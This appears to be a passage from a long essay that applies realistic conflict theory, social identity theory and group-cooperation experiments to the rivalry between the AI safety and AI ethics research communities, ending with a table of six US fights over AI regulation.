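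Realistic conflict theory can explain why most of the complaints and confrontational papers come from the ethics side, if ethics researchers are the ones who think they are losing this competition. But they could write the same papers simply because they think the safety arguments are wrong.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument more formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

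In this version of the argument, companies get most of the benefit. Ethics researchers can lose even if safety researchers gain nothing, so the argument is only partly about competition between the two communities. An ethics researcher who accepts it would resent safety researchers for being useful to the industry, even if she had never lost a grant to them.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Co-author Risto Uuk is not neutral, since he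 works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues do concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and toxic content out of training data might do nothing about existential risk.

The Californian example shows that legislators can deal with present harms while people around them are talking about extinction, but not how many more such bills they would have passed otherwise. The same difficulty affects a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which Häggström summarises. Grunewald followed several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the burst of publicity about existential risk that spring, and they mostly went up over the rest of the year. This counts against the idea that extinction had taken all the attention. But ChatGPT had made everyone more interested in AI, and ethics might have gained even more without the competition, like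 the researchers who received $60 million instead of $75 million. Häggström acknowledges that confounding factors rule out strong causal conclusions.

Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the argument over attention is really about status. They point out that nobody says complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, even though newspapers have limited room for both. The same people tend to make both complaints, so attention to either raises their standing. In AI, extinction and bias have different advocates. When a government takes extinction seriously, this suggests Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Timnit Gebru was wrong, and people may then listen less to Gebru about bias as well.

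If that is correct, the two communities are still competing for something scarce, namely prestige. This conflict would be harder to resolve than one over grants, because a government can increase a research budget much more easily than it can make two opposed experts both look right. The suspicion is hard to test, since people rarely admit to this motive and few may be aware of having it.

It is also a little uncharitable. Someone who thinks that AI will not cause human extinction has an obvious reason to object to spending money on the problem, regardless of how the spending affects anyone's reputation. Häggström thinks Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, is wrong to call existential risk a "ghost story", but he grants that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. Much of the dispute over distraction therefore depends on whether the danger is real. A researcher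 who is sure it isn't will regard even the $90 million in the last row of the table as wasted, although her own field gets an extra $10 million.

### Experiments on newspaper headlines

The claim that stories about extinction reduce people's concern about present harms is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

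Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

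The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
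| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had some effect. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only one of those is reliably different from zero. Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact.

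The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051), which is too close to ignore. But the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. The p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report implies a plausible range in Study 3 from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. The drop was probably a fluke, but it might depend on how the question is asked or who answers it. Participants in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, and only Study 2 included Britons.

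More encouragingly, in an earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström also describes, people who first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support work on AI ethics problems. In that case, worry about one danger seems to have increased worry about the other, much as in the example where publicity enlarges the whole budget.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's result that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her caution is justified, because participants rating risks on a scale don't have to choose between them. They can give bias and extinction ten points each, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. The experiments therefore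 show that worrying about one risk doesn't reduce worry about the other, at least in the short term and among people filling in a questionnaire.

Another problem is that the control group saw no headlines at all. In practice, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software to make room, and readers would then learn nothing from the dropped story. Finding that the extinction story itself did readers no harm doesn't rule out this kind of distraction.

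### Funders, journals and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi did not study the small groups of people who control most of what researchers compete for. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* distinguishes surveys of the general public from surveys of AI experts and of elites such as policymakers, and results from one group may not hold for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts the headline experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

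Public opinion is probably most informative about legislators, who have to win elections. If voters remain worried about job losses and misinformation, politicians have some reason to keep working on those problems. But a legislature has limited days for hearings, and a committee that uses one for runaway AI cannot use it for facial recognition, though voters' worries may affect which subject it chooses.

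A foundation has even less need to consult the public. Its staff may divide up next year's money after talking to a few dozen experts, so if a handful of people change their minds, millions of dollars could move without any change showing up in a public survey. Journals and conferences can often publish more papers online, but they still need reviewers, and a conference can have only a few keynote speakers. Finding out whether safety displaces ethics in these places would require comparing grant records, hearing schedules and conference programmes over several years, and separating the effect of publicity about extinction from the effect of AI's general growth.

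### Whether the two fields share their funders

The two communities compete directly for money only if they ask the same funders for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the two have different funding sources, but they did not measure this. They also leave open whether some kinds of funding encourage confrontation.

The philanthropic grants that are easy to trace suggest that AI safety and AI ethics had separate funders. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute, DAIR. The MacArthur Foundation had also supported both organisations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was a central funder of safety work. If it had given less to safety, it would more likely have given the money to one of its other causes than to DAIR.

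These are a few grants to two prominent organisations, and most research funding comes from other sources. Academics in both fields apply for government grants and university posts, and researchers from both have worked in the same companies. A manager there with a limited hiring budget may well have to choose between someone to study bias and someone to study deception by AI systems. A foundation that is new to AI has not yet committed to either field, so both communities have reason to seek its funding.

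The theory therefore predicts less direct rivalry over philanthropic money than the public quarrel would suggest, and more where both communities depend on the same people, such as newspaper editors, legislators and company managers. This roughly matches the complaints, which are more often about attention and influence than about a particular lost grant. Ethics researchers may still resent the safety community's wealthy donors, but if those donors would never have funded ethics work, the resentment comes from comparison with a richer group rather than from losing money to it. Campbell's version of the theory does little to explain that kind of resentment.

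### What should end the hostility

According to realistic conflict theory, hostility should fall when what the groups compete for stops being scarce or their goals stop conflicting, even if their members never meet. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher should become less hostile if a new funder supports both fields generously, or if legislators set aside separate time for present harms and catastrophic ones. Having the two researchers meet over dinner should achieve little if they are about to compete for the same job.

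In *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, Brewer traces this idea to William Graham Sumner, who argued in 1906 that groups formed because people had to band together to compete for scarce resources. On his account, we would expect neither strong loyalty to one's own group nor hostility to others without scarcity and conflict.

The theory predicts that if money for both fields rises and each can see that the other's success doesn't harm it, ethics papers will become less confrontational over the following years, even if the two communities go on publishing separately. Grunewald's figures are early evidence against the theory, because complaints about distraction surged in 2023 while resources for ethics were apparently growing. Researchers may have misjudged their situation, or resources may have grown less than they otherwise would have.

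Robbers Cave also suggests that ending competition may not reduce hostility quickly, since the food fights came after the tournament was over. Scarcity may not even be necessary for group bias. Tajfel and Turner cite experiments in which people favoured their own group when there was no conflict of interest.

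## Group identity as a source of hostility

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, was looking for a situation in which people would not favour their own group. According to Otten's *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (2016), he and his colleagues planned to start with groups that had nothing at stake between them, then add features one by one until discrimination appeared. It appeared in the first version, before they had added any features.

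### Dots, paintings and money

For the experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) recruited boys of 14 and 15. Some estimated how many dots they saw on a screen, and others said whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. The researchers then assigned each boy to a group at random but told him privately that it was based on his answers. Working alone, he divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give any to himself.

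For each decision, the boy chose one pair of amounts from a row called a matrix. In one matrix, he could give a member of his own group from 7 to 19 points, but each extra point also gave a member of the other group two more. The 13 pairs ran 7/1, 8/3, 9/5 and so on up to 19/25.

| What the boy wants | Own group | Other group | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest lead over the other group | 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
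| Equal shares | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| The most for both groups together | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| The most for his own group | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |

A boy who only wanted money for his group should have chosen 19/25. Choosing 7/1 gives his group 12 fewer points, and its only benefit is that his group gets more than the other group.

A choice in the middle of the row is harder to interpret, so researchers also present the matrix with the groups swapped. The boy's own group can then get from 1 to 25 points, and 25/19 gives it both the most money and the biggest lead. Someone who cares only about the total will choose the same end both times, while someone who wants his group to be ahead will choose opposite ends. The distance between the two answers is a "pull" score, one of the measures that the psychologist Richard Ramsey (2025) describes in *Group bias and discrimination*.

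Fairness influenced the boys a good deal, but on the whole they favoured their own group, and sometimes gave up money to put it further ahead of the other. Otten gives the example of choosing 11/9 over 12/11, which gives the ingroup one point fewer but widens its lead from one point to two. In several later experiments, participants were also less generous to two members of the other group than to two members of their own, though generosity would have taken nothing from their own group.

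The basic effect has held up well. The favouritism persisted even when Michael Billig and Tajfel told participants that the groups were random. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found it in every country they studied, though its size varied substantially. Overall, the odds of a generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. In most of the countries, people who were generally more generous also discriminated more between the groups. Being kind or working for a good cause evidently offers little protection against this bias.

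### Why a trivial group should matter

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory partly to explain these results. They define social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories they feel they belong to. People first sort themselves and others into categories (categorization). They may then take one of these categories as part of who they are (identification). Finally, they compare their group with others. A group has high or low prestige only in relation to other groups, so people who want to think well of themselves look for comparisons that favor their own group. The boys used money because it was the only thing they could compare.

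This process requires people to see themselves as members of the group, not just to be labeled as members by outsiders. If a statistician who studies bias in lending doesn't think of herself as an AI ethicist, an attack on AI ethics shouldn't hurt her self-esteem. The other group must also seem worth comparing with, and the situation must allow a comparison on something both groups value.

Groups can compete without wanting the same scarce thing. Tajfel and Turner give the example of workers who don't particularly want a raise but act to stop another group's pay from catching up with theirs. They call this social competition, as opposed to the realistic competition that Sherif studied. Social competition would explain why ethics researchers might resent a budget increase that still leaves them with less than safety researchers, a reaction that realistic conflict theory has trouble explaining.

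### Responses to a lower rank

Members of a group that compares badly with another can respond in several ways. Tajfel and Turner expect many to try to join the higher-status group if they can leave their own. This may improve their own position, but it doesn't help those who stay, and it makes it harder for the group to act together.

When a low-ranked group is difficult to leave and its rank seems fixed, members tend to change how they compare themselves with others. They may compare something new, as in a French study where children with poorer materials for building a hut than their rivals turned to making things around it. They may also treat a supposed defect as a merit, as in the slogan "Black is beautiful", or compare themselves with a group that is doing even worse. These responses protect self-esteem and can prevent conflict, but resources remain unequally distributed.

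Open competition is most likely when people cannot or will not leave their group and think the ranking of groups is unfair and could change. Tajfel and Turner observe that a group that thinks it lost fairly may accept the result and even come to think better of the winners. The higher-ranked group can also become hostile, especially if it believes it earned its position and sees it under threat. In more recent experiments that Otten describes, Harvey and Bourhis had participants play with Monopoly money. Poor groups favoured their own members regardless of how the wealth had been gained, but rich groups did so strongly only when they had gained their wealth by merit.

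It is unclear which of the two AI communities has lower status. Safety may have more money and influence, as ethics researchers tend to think, but ethics has peer-reviewed conferences, which count for a lot in academia. Each community can choose the comparison that favors it. Safety researchers might stress the scale of the harms they hope to prevent, and ethics researchers might stress that the harms they study have already happened. Both are good reasons to value the work.

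Researchers can change fields, so under the theory we would expect some dissatisfied researchers to move instead of fighting. But as a conflict intensifies, people begin to treat those who switch sides as traitors, and a researcher who could easily move in principle may lose most of her friends if she does.

### Reciprocity and other explanations

The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues explained the same favouritism without appealing to self-esteem. In their account, called bounded generalized reciprocity, people expect favours to circulate within a group. Someone who helps a fellow member gains a good reputation in the group, and another member may help them later. People don't expect this from outsiders.

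The two theories make different predictions about how I treat a partner who doesn't know which group I belong to. If I favour my group to feel better about myself, the partner's ignorance shouldn't matter. If I do it because I expect favours in return, I have no reason to favour a partner who can't tell that we're in the same group. In a Japanese experiment with 73 participants, people who believed that their partner didn't know their group cooperated no more with ingroup partners than with outgroup ones.

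That is a serious problem for social identity theory, but it may not refute it. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperated more with ingroup members by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). A slight preference remained even when people did not depend on each other, which reciprocity does not readily explain. People probably favor their own group both because they identify with it and because they expect reciprocity, and reciprocity may well matter more where people have to cooperate.

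Reciprocity could also explain much of what researchers have measured in the AI communities. Safety researchers may share job advertisements with people who are likely to return the favour, or invite them to co-author papers. If safety and ethics researchers each expect such favours mainly from their own community, most co-authorships will fall within one community even if neither group dislikes the other.

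Another challenge comes from Ramsey and Eliane Deschrijver, who removed the groups altogether. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) describes their seven experiments with more than 1,400 people in Britain. Participants chose between paintings, estimated numbers of dots or tossed a coin, then gave money to one other person, knowing only that person's result on the same task. On average, they gave 43.1% more to someone whose result matched theirs, even when the task was a coin toss.

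Some of what Tajfel attributed to groups may therefore be a liking for people who resemble us. Billig and Tajfel's experiment suggests this isn't the full explanation, because random groups led to more discrimination than similarity without groups did. Deschrijver's participants may also have thought of themselves as heads people or tails people without being prompted. But if a difference between two individuals is enough to cause discrimination, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could get on badly without thinking about camps.

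An older complaint is that the experiments are artificial. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that participants cannot divide money by the considerations people normally use, such as merit, need or past dealings, and may guess what the experimenter wants. Tajfel and Turner partly answered the second point by reporting that only a tiny minority of participants, when questioned afterwards, had some idea of the hypothesis, and that these few did not always conform to it. The first point is harder to answer, because a researcher reading a paper from the other community can consider its content as well as the author's affiliation, whereas Tajfel's boys knew only each recipient's code number and group.

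### Favouring one's own group without hating the other

In *Ingroup love or outgroup hate* (1999), Marilynn Brewer argues that attachment to one's own group and dislike of others are separate, and that much discrimination comes from treating insiders especially well. For example, an editor who gives extra help to young authors from her own field is unfair to the rest, but she may not wish them harm. Brewer's argument is probably the most important objection to explaining hostility by group identity.

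The minimal group experiments explain preference for one's own group much better than they explain the insults in the AI dispute. According to Otten, participants in these experiments reliably favour their own group when giving out rewards, but mostly stop doing so when giving out punishments or unpleasant descriptions. Later attempts to reproduce this difference have had mixed results. Research on cooperation has also generally found extra generosity towards insiders rather than reduced generosity towards outsiders. Even Tajfel and Turner wrote that rating another group as inferior is different from being hostile to it.

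Preference for one's own group turns into hostility only when something else is present. Brewer suggests several such factors, including a perceived threat and the belief that one's own moral rules are absolute, so that people who don't follow them deserve contempt. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, a review by Pechar and Kranton (2016) of four decades of minimal group studies, has broadly similar findings. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas summarise it in *Minimal Group Effect*, people discriminated more when they seemed to have chosen their group or to share a common fate with its members, and when researchers encouraged them to see the other group as immoral. Reminders of equality reduced the bias.

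AI researchers choose their fields, often for moral reasons, and some think the other field does harm. They may therefore be more prone to hostility than boys who had apparently preferred Klee. But what their colleagues approve of could matter just as much. In an experiment, *Egalitarian norms can deflate identity-bias link in real-life groups* (2025) found an average bias score of 6.77 when participants' own group had a norm of favouritism and 2.51 when it had a norm of equal treatment. The difference between people who identified strongly and weakly with their group was smaller, 5.60 against 3.68. If a community applauds posts that mock the other one, its members are likely to write more of them, including members who don't feel very strongly about the matter.

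### Signs of identity in the AI dispute

If group identity contributes to the hostility, it should affect how researchers talk about each other and whom they believe. Labels are the easiest sign to find. Bristow and colleagues object to most of the usual ones. Calling bias a "near-term" problem can suggest that people who work on it are short-sighted, while "long-term" is flattering to those who claim to look further ahead. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by biased software is not a safety problem for the person arrested. Longtermism is also a position in ethics, so using "ethics" as the name of only one of the communities is a poor choice.

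Labels are weak evidence, though, because people also need them to refer to things. Contempt is better evidence, and Bristow and colleagues collected examples from both sides. Critics of the safety community have called its concerns a fetish, pseudo-religious and devoid of value, and have called language models "spicy autocorrect". People on the safety side have dismissed the concerns of ethics researchers as politically one-sided "pet issues", and some gloated when newspapers took up their own ideas. The gloating fits social identity theory rather well, since press attention has evidently become a measure of which group is ahead. But these are selected examples, so we can't infer much from them about how most researchers talk.

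The most telling sign would be distrust of a claim because of who made it. Two experiments that Otten reviews show how this can happen. In one, preschool children saw a member of their own minimal group misname familiar objects and a member of the other group name them correctly. When the children later had to choose whom to trust about an unfamiliar object, they did not prefer the person who had been right. In the other, people were better at building an object from instructions when they thought a member of their own group had written them.

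A similar experiment with AI researchers would be simple. All of them would read the same argument, for example that companies should report serious failures of their models, but half would be told it came from DAIR and half that it came from the Future of Life Institute. If the name changed how convincing they found the argument, identity or reputation would be affecting their judgement. No such study seems to exist. The reply to the pause letter is some evidence against blanket distrust, since it endorsed part of the letter it was attacking.

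Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because past conduct is a good reason to trust some people less than others. A researcher who thinks a company's safety team has misled the public before is not being tribal when she checks its next report more carefully.

### Claims that psychology cannot settle

Some of the harshest writing in the dispute makes arguments about ideas and history, and pointing out which group the writers belong to does not answer those arguments. The best known example is Gebru and Torres's critique of what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres think these overlapping movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or exceed people at practically everything.

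Gebru and Torres argue that developers can test a system built for a specific purpose against that purpose, but that nobody has defined AGI well enough to test whether it is safe. They say so many organisations treat building AGI as an obvious goal because of the TESCREAL movements, whose ideas and communities they trace to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members speak of safety and benefit to humanity while creating systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

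Bristow and colleagues report that critics reply that this argument conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. The second reply is strong because an idea's origin doesn't make it false, but it doesn't address the point about testing or show that the history is wrong. The critique also fits some targets better than others. A safety researcher who wants companies to stop building AGI agrees with Gebru and Torres about what companies should do, though for very different reasons.

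Social identity theory can help explain why an acronym that joins seven movements into one caught on, since people in conflict tend to see the other group as uniform. Judging whether the seven movements belong together instead requires reading what their members wrote and finding out who funded and influenced whom.

Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, argued in a 2023 blog post that it is ahistorical to speak of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, because the two were never united. In her account, scholars were already studying the harms of automated systems, and the people who feared an all-powerful AI did not join them or build on their work. She also thinks that presenting the two as sides in a debate treats fantasies as equal to harm that is really happening.

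She seems to be right about the history. The fields have different origins, and Bristow and colleagues say that in many cases the two have not substantively interacted. This also matters for the psychology, because there may be no earlier unity to restore. But the history doesn't show that the fears are fantasies, since two fields can have entirely separate histories and both be right about the dangers they study.

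Safety researchers' complaints deserve the same treatment. According to Bristow and colleagues, they object that ethics researchers dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and often with insults. Safety researchers say AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and nobody yet has a way to ensure that an AI system's goals are compatible with human ones. Some also report that colleagues have punished them, socially or professionally, for raising the subject in good faith.

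Whether reliable methods of control exist is a technical question, and whether someone lost an invitation or a job over their views is a factual one, so wounded group pride cannot account for all of this. Ethics researchers have a similar grievance, that others have dismissed their concerns as merely about status. A psychologist who explained away either community's complaints would be repeating the behaviour that both complain about.

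### People who belong to more than one group

Researchers also belong to universities, professions, companies and countries, and hold opinions on many questions besides extinction and bias. These memberships and opinions are cross-cutting when they divide people along different lines from the main conflict. Suppose each AI community has 100 researchers, all with a view on whether companies should release their models openly. If 50 in each community are in favour, a safety researcher who is in favour has 50 allies among the ethics researchers and 50 opponents among the safety researchers. If 95 ethics researchers are in favour and 95 safety researchers are against, the question becomes another thing for the communities to quarrel about.

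Political scientists call the second pattern sorting. Bristow and colleagues warn that it makes stereotyping easier and raises the risk that a conflict will escalate. Less sorted communities have more people whom Bristow and colleagues call surprising validators, who can make one group understandable to another because nobody expected them to support its view. For example, if a researcher known for her work on runaway AI tells safety colleagues that biased policing software is a serious danger, they are likely to be more receptive to her than to an ethics researcher who makes the same case, because they can't attribute her opinion to group loyalty.

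Many authors in Roytburg and Miller's network used the vocabulary of both fields, but that does not mean both communities trust them. Tajfel and Turner's point about traitors also suggests that surprising validators become less effective as hostility grows, just when they would be most useful. If the researcher's safety colleagues decide that she has gone over to the other side, her support will no longer surprise them.

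### Hostility after competition

Social identity theory differs most clearly from realistic conflict theory in predicting that hostility can continue after groups stop competing for resources. If a new funder gave both communities all the money they need, their members would still have the same labels and friends, and probably the same memories of being insulted. They could also still compare themselves with each other, over prizes or over who was right about AI, so hostility could continue for years.

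Making the groups more alike could even increase the bias between them. Tajfel and Turner describe an experiment by Turner in which 144 male students worked in groups of three on a discussion task and then rated their own and another group's work. On some measures, they favoured their own group more when the other group studied the same kind of subject. But similarity increased this bias only when students had been told that arts students were definitely better at such tasks than science students.

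If a company merges its bias team with its team on catastrophic risks, calls the result "AI safety" and pays everyone equally, realistic conflict theory gives little reason to expect new hostility, as long as the two teams' goals are compatible. But the ethics researchers have lost the name that set their work apart, and may now have to work under the name of the group they least want to resemble. Tajfel and Turner thought that preventing a group from being distinct in ways it values would lead to open conflict, though they said that nobody had yet tested this. If they were right, complaints after such a merger would be more about the department's name and who gets credit for its work than about budgets.

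## When a regulatory fight counts as a shared goal

A regulatory fight is a superordinate goal in Sherif's sense only if AI safety and AI ethics researchers need each other to win it. Regulation is the obvious place to look for such a goal because they support many of the same policies, but two groups can agree on a policy without needing each other to get it.

His definition, together with his prediction that hostility falls further each time the groups cooperate, gives four conditions for a regulatory fight:

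1. Members of both communities strongly want the outcome.
2. Neither community can get it alone.
3. They work for it together.
4. Such occasions recur.

The word "members" excludes agreements made only between leaders. Sherif considered making peace through the groups' leaders alone but decided against it, because a leader who negotiates too far out of step with the group will lose his followers. If the directors of two advocacy organisations agree on a joint letter, the researchers who have been insulting each other may never read it.

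Working together also differs from working in parallel. At Robbers Cave, the boys worked together when both groups pulled on the same rope. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher visit the same senator on different days to oppose the same bill, the two visits may impress the senator more than one would, but neither researcher has had to rely on the other.

### How much each side needs the other

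Needing help is a matter of degree. In one hypothetical campaign for an AI law, safety researchers have a 10% chance of winning alone and a 60% chance if ethics researchers join them. In another, they have a 50% chance alone and a 60% chance together. The joint campaigns are equally likely to succeed, but the ethics researchers' help adds 50 percentage points in the first and only 10 in the second.

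Suppose the law is worth 100 points to the safety researchers, and that they lose 20 points in time and concessions by working with people they dislike. In the first campaign, an alliance gains them 50 points before that loss, so they should accept it. In the second, an alliance gains them only 10, so they would do better alone. Only the first campaign is much like a superordinate goal.

The ethics researchers have to do the same calculation with their own numbers. If the law is worth only 30 points to them, joining the first campaign gains them 15 points (50% of 30), which is less than the 20 they give up by joining. The safety researchers need their help, but the ethics researchers have no good reason to join. A goal can therefore fully meet the second condition and still fail the first.

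Ethics researchers might also oppose the law. If their opposition would cut the chance of winning the second campaign from 50% to 20%, their staying silent instead would raise it by 30 percentage points, and their active help would add only another 10. The safety researchers would then mainly want a truce, which doesn't require the two groups to work together.

Real campaigners don't know these odds. The camp staff could convince the boys that they needed each other, but nobody can do that for researchers. They may well overestimate their side's influence on a legislature and so underestimate their need for allies.

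### What failure does to former rivals

All of the shared tasks at Robbers Cave succeeded, so the study couldn't show whether the boys came to like each other because they had worked together or because they had succeeded. Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger separated the effects of cooperation and success in an experiment published in 1977. A 1973 manuscript by Worchel, *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, describes what is apparently the same experiment in detail.

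The 494 participants were students at the University of North Carolina. They came in sessions of eight to twelve and drew coloured slips to form a Red group and a Blue group. Each group planned treatment for a troubled boy from his case history, then made as many words as possible from the letters of "industriously". Some pairs of groups competed for a prize of 50 cents a person. Other pairs had their work combined and would win or lose together. The rest worked independently, and no one in the study found out who had won.

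The experimenter then merged the two groups for two more tasks, writing a toothpaste slogan and allocating trucks to drivers, with another 50 cents each at stake. The experimenter typed each answer into a teletype, pretended to receive a verdict, and told the merged group that it had either succeeded at both tasks or failed at both, regardless of the quality of its work.

Students rated one another from 1 (liked very much) to 31 (disliked very much), so lower numbers mean more liking. The table shows their average ratings of people from the other original group. The "before" figures are the "after" ratings plus the reported changes.

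| Earlier relationship | Joint tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competed | Succeeded | 16.5 | 10.3 |
| Competed | Failed | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| Worked independently | Succeeded | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| Worked independently | Failed | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Cooperated | Succeeded | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Cooperated | Failed | 11.7 | 9.0 |

Joint success removed nearly all the ill feeling that competition had caused. After joint failure, former rivals liked each other less than before they had started. When students listed the three people in the room they would most like as friends, former rivals who had failed together named an average of 0.22 people from the other group, while those who had succeeded together named 1.25.

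Failure does not seem to have harmed relations between groups without a history of rivalry. Worchel says that failure brought previously cooperative groups closer together than success did. That is true of whom they named as friends, but their liking for each other improved by almost the same amount after failure as after success.

Worchel speculates that former rivals have a scapegoat ready because they already think badly of each other. After an AI bill fails, a safety researcher could easily blame lukewarm support from the ethics side, while an ethics researcher could say that talk of extinction made the whole effort look ridiculous.

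Among former rivals, success improved liking by 6.23 points and failure worsened it by 2.46. If those figures carried over, a joint campaign with a 60% chance of winning would improve liking by about 2.8 points on average, while one with a 15% chance would worsen it by about 1.2. The average effect would be positive only if the chance of winning were above about 28%. The laws that most clearly require both communities are likely to be the hardest to pass, so campaigns for them could fall below that threshold.

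The figures surely don't carry over. The students had known each other for perhaps an hour, had 50 cents at stake and heard a clear verdict within minutes. They also had nobody outside the room to blame, whereas campaigners who lose can blame industry lobbyists. But the experiment does undermine the idea that any joint campaign is worth running to improve relations. Worchel thought hostile groups might withstand a failure if they had first had enough successes together, though he had not tested this. If he was right, the two communities should start with a small campaign they are likely to win, such as one for a clause protecting whistleblowers.

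### Whether each group needs its own job

Even a successful campaign may leave both groups resentful if, like the merged company department, it blurs what sets them apart.

Jean-Claude Deschamps and Rupert Brown tested this in *Superordinate goals and intergroup conflict* (1983). Fifty-five arts and science students worked in groups towards a substantial financial reward that required cooperation. The two groups had either comparable roles in the task or roles too different to compare. Half the students knew that the groups were divided by faculty, and the other half thought the division was arbitrary. Before and after the task, Deschamps and Brown measured how much the groups liked each other and how far members set their own group apart from the other.

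When students knew they were representing arts or science, similar roles led them to distinguish the groups more sharply. When the groups seemed arbitrary, similar roles reduced liking for the other group. The two effects appeared on different measures, and there were only 55 students across four conditions, so the exact pattern deserves little weight. But in both cases, the harm came from giving the groups similar roles.

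In a 1987 experiment, Brown and Gillian Wade varied the groups' relative status and how clear each group's role was, and measured attitudes and task performance. They reportedly found friendlier attitudes when each group made a clearly separate contribution.

Worchel, Axsom and colleagues (1978) predicted the opposite, that cooperation would increase liking to the extent that it erased the old group identities. They tested this by dressing their groups in either matching or different uniforms. Whether two groups should keep their identities is a larger question than how they should divide tasks, but Deschamps and Brown's results at least suggest that two proud groups should not be asked to do the same thing.

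A joint letter gives every signatory the same job. Drafting a bill leaves more room for separate contributions. Ethics researchers could bring documented cases of harm and write the duties of organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, while safety researchers could write the tests for dangerous capabilities. Audits would be awkward because both fields have their own methods for auditing AI systems. If a law created a single auditing scheme, each community might regard its own method as the real one.

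### Six fights over AI law

The table applies the first three conditions to six fights. Nobody has surveyed the two communities about these measures, so the entries about what they wanted and needed are judgements based on each measure's content and who campaigned.

| Fight | Aim | Did both communities want it? | Did they need each other? | Did their researchers work together? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
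| California's SB 1047, 2024 | New law | Safety yes, ethics doubtful | Unclear | Little sign of it | Governor vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Block | Yes | Probably not | Mostly in parallel | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Block | Probably | Probably not | Little sign of it | Still in force, no court ruling |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Block or amend | Probably | Unclear | Little sign of it | Sponsors narrowed it |
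| Letter to the Senate, September 2026 | New law | Safety yes, ethics partly | Unclear | No well-known ethics researcher signed | No law so far |
| Frontier AI bills, late 2026 | New law | Safety yes, ethics unclear | Unclear | Little sign of it | No law so far |

Six fights in under three years may satisfy the fourth condition if the same people take part each time, as the boys in Sherif's study did. If different people take part in each fight, no pair of researchers gets the repeated experience that is supposed to reduce hostility.

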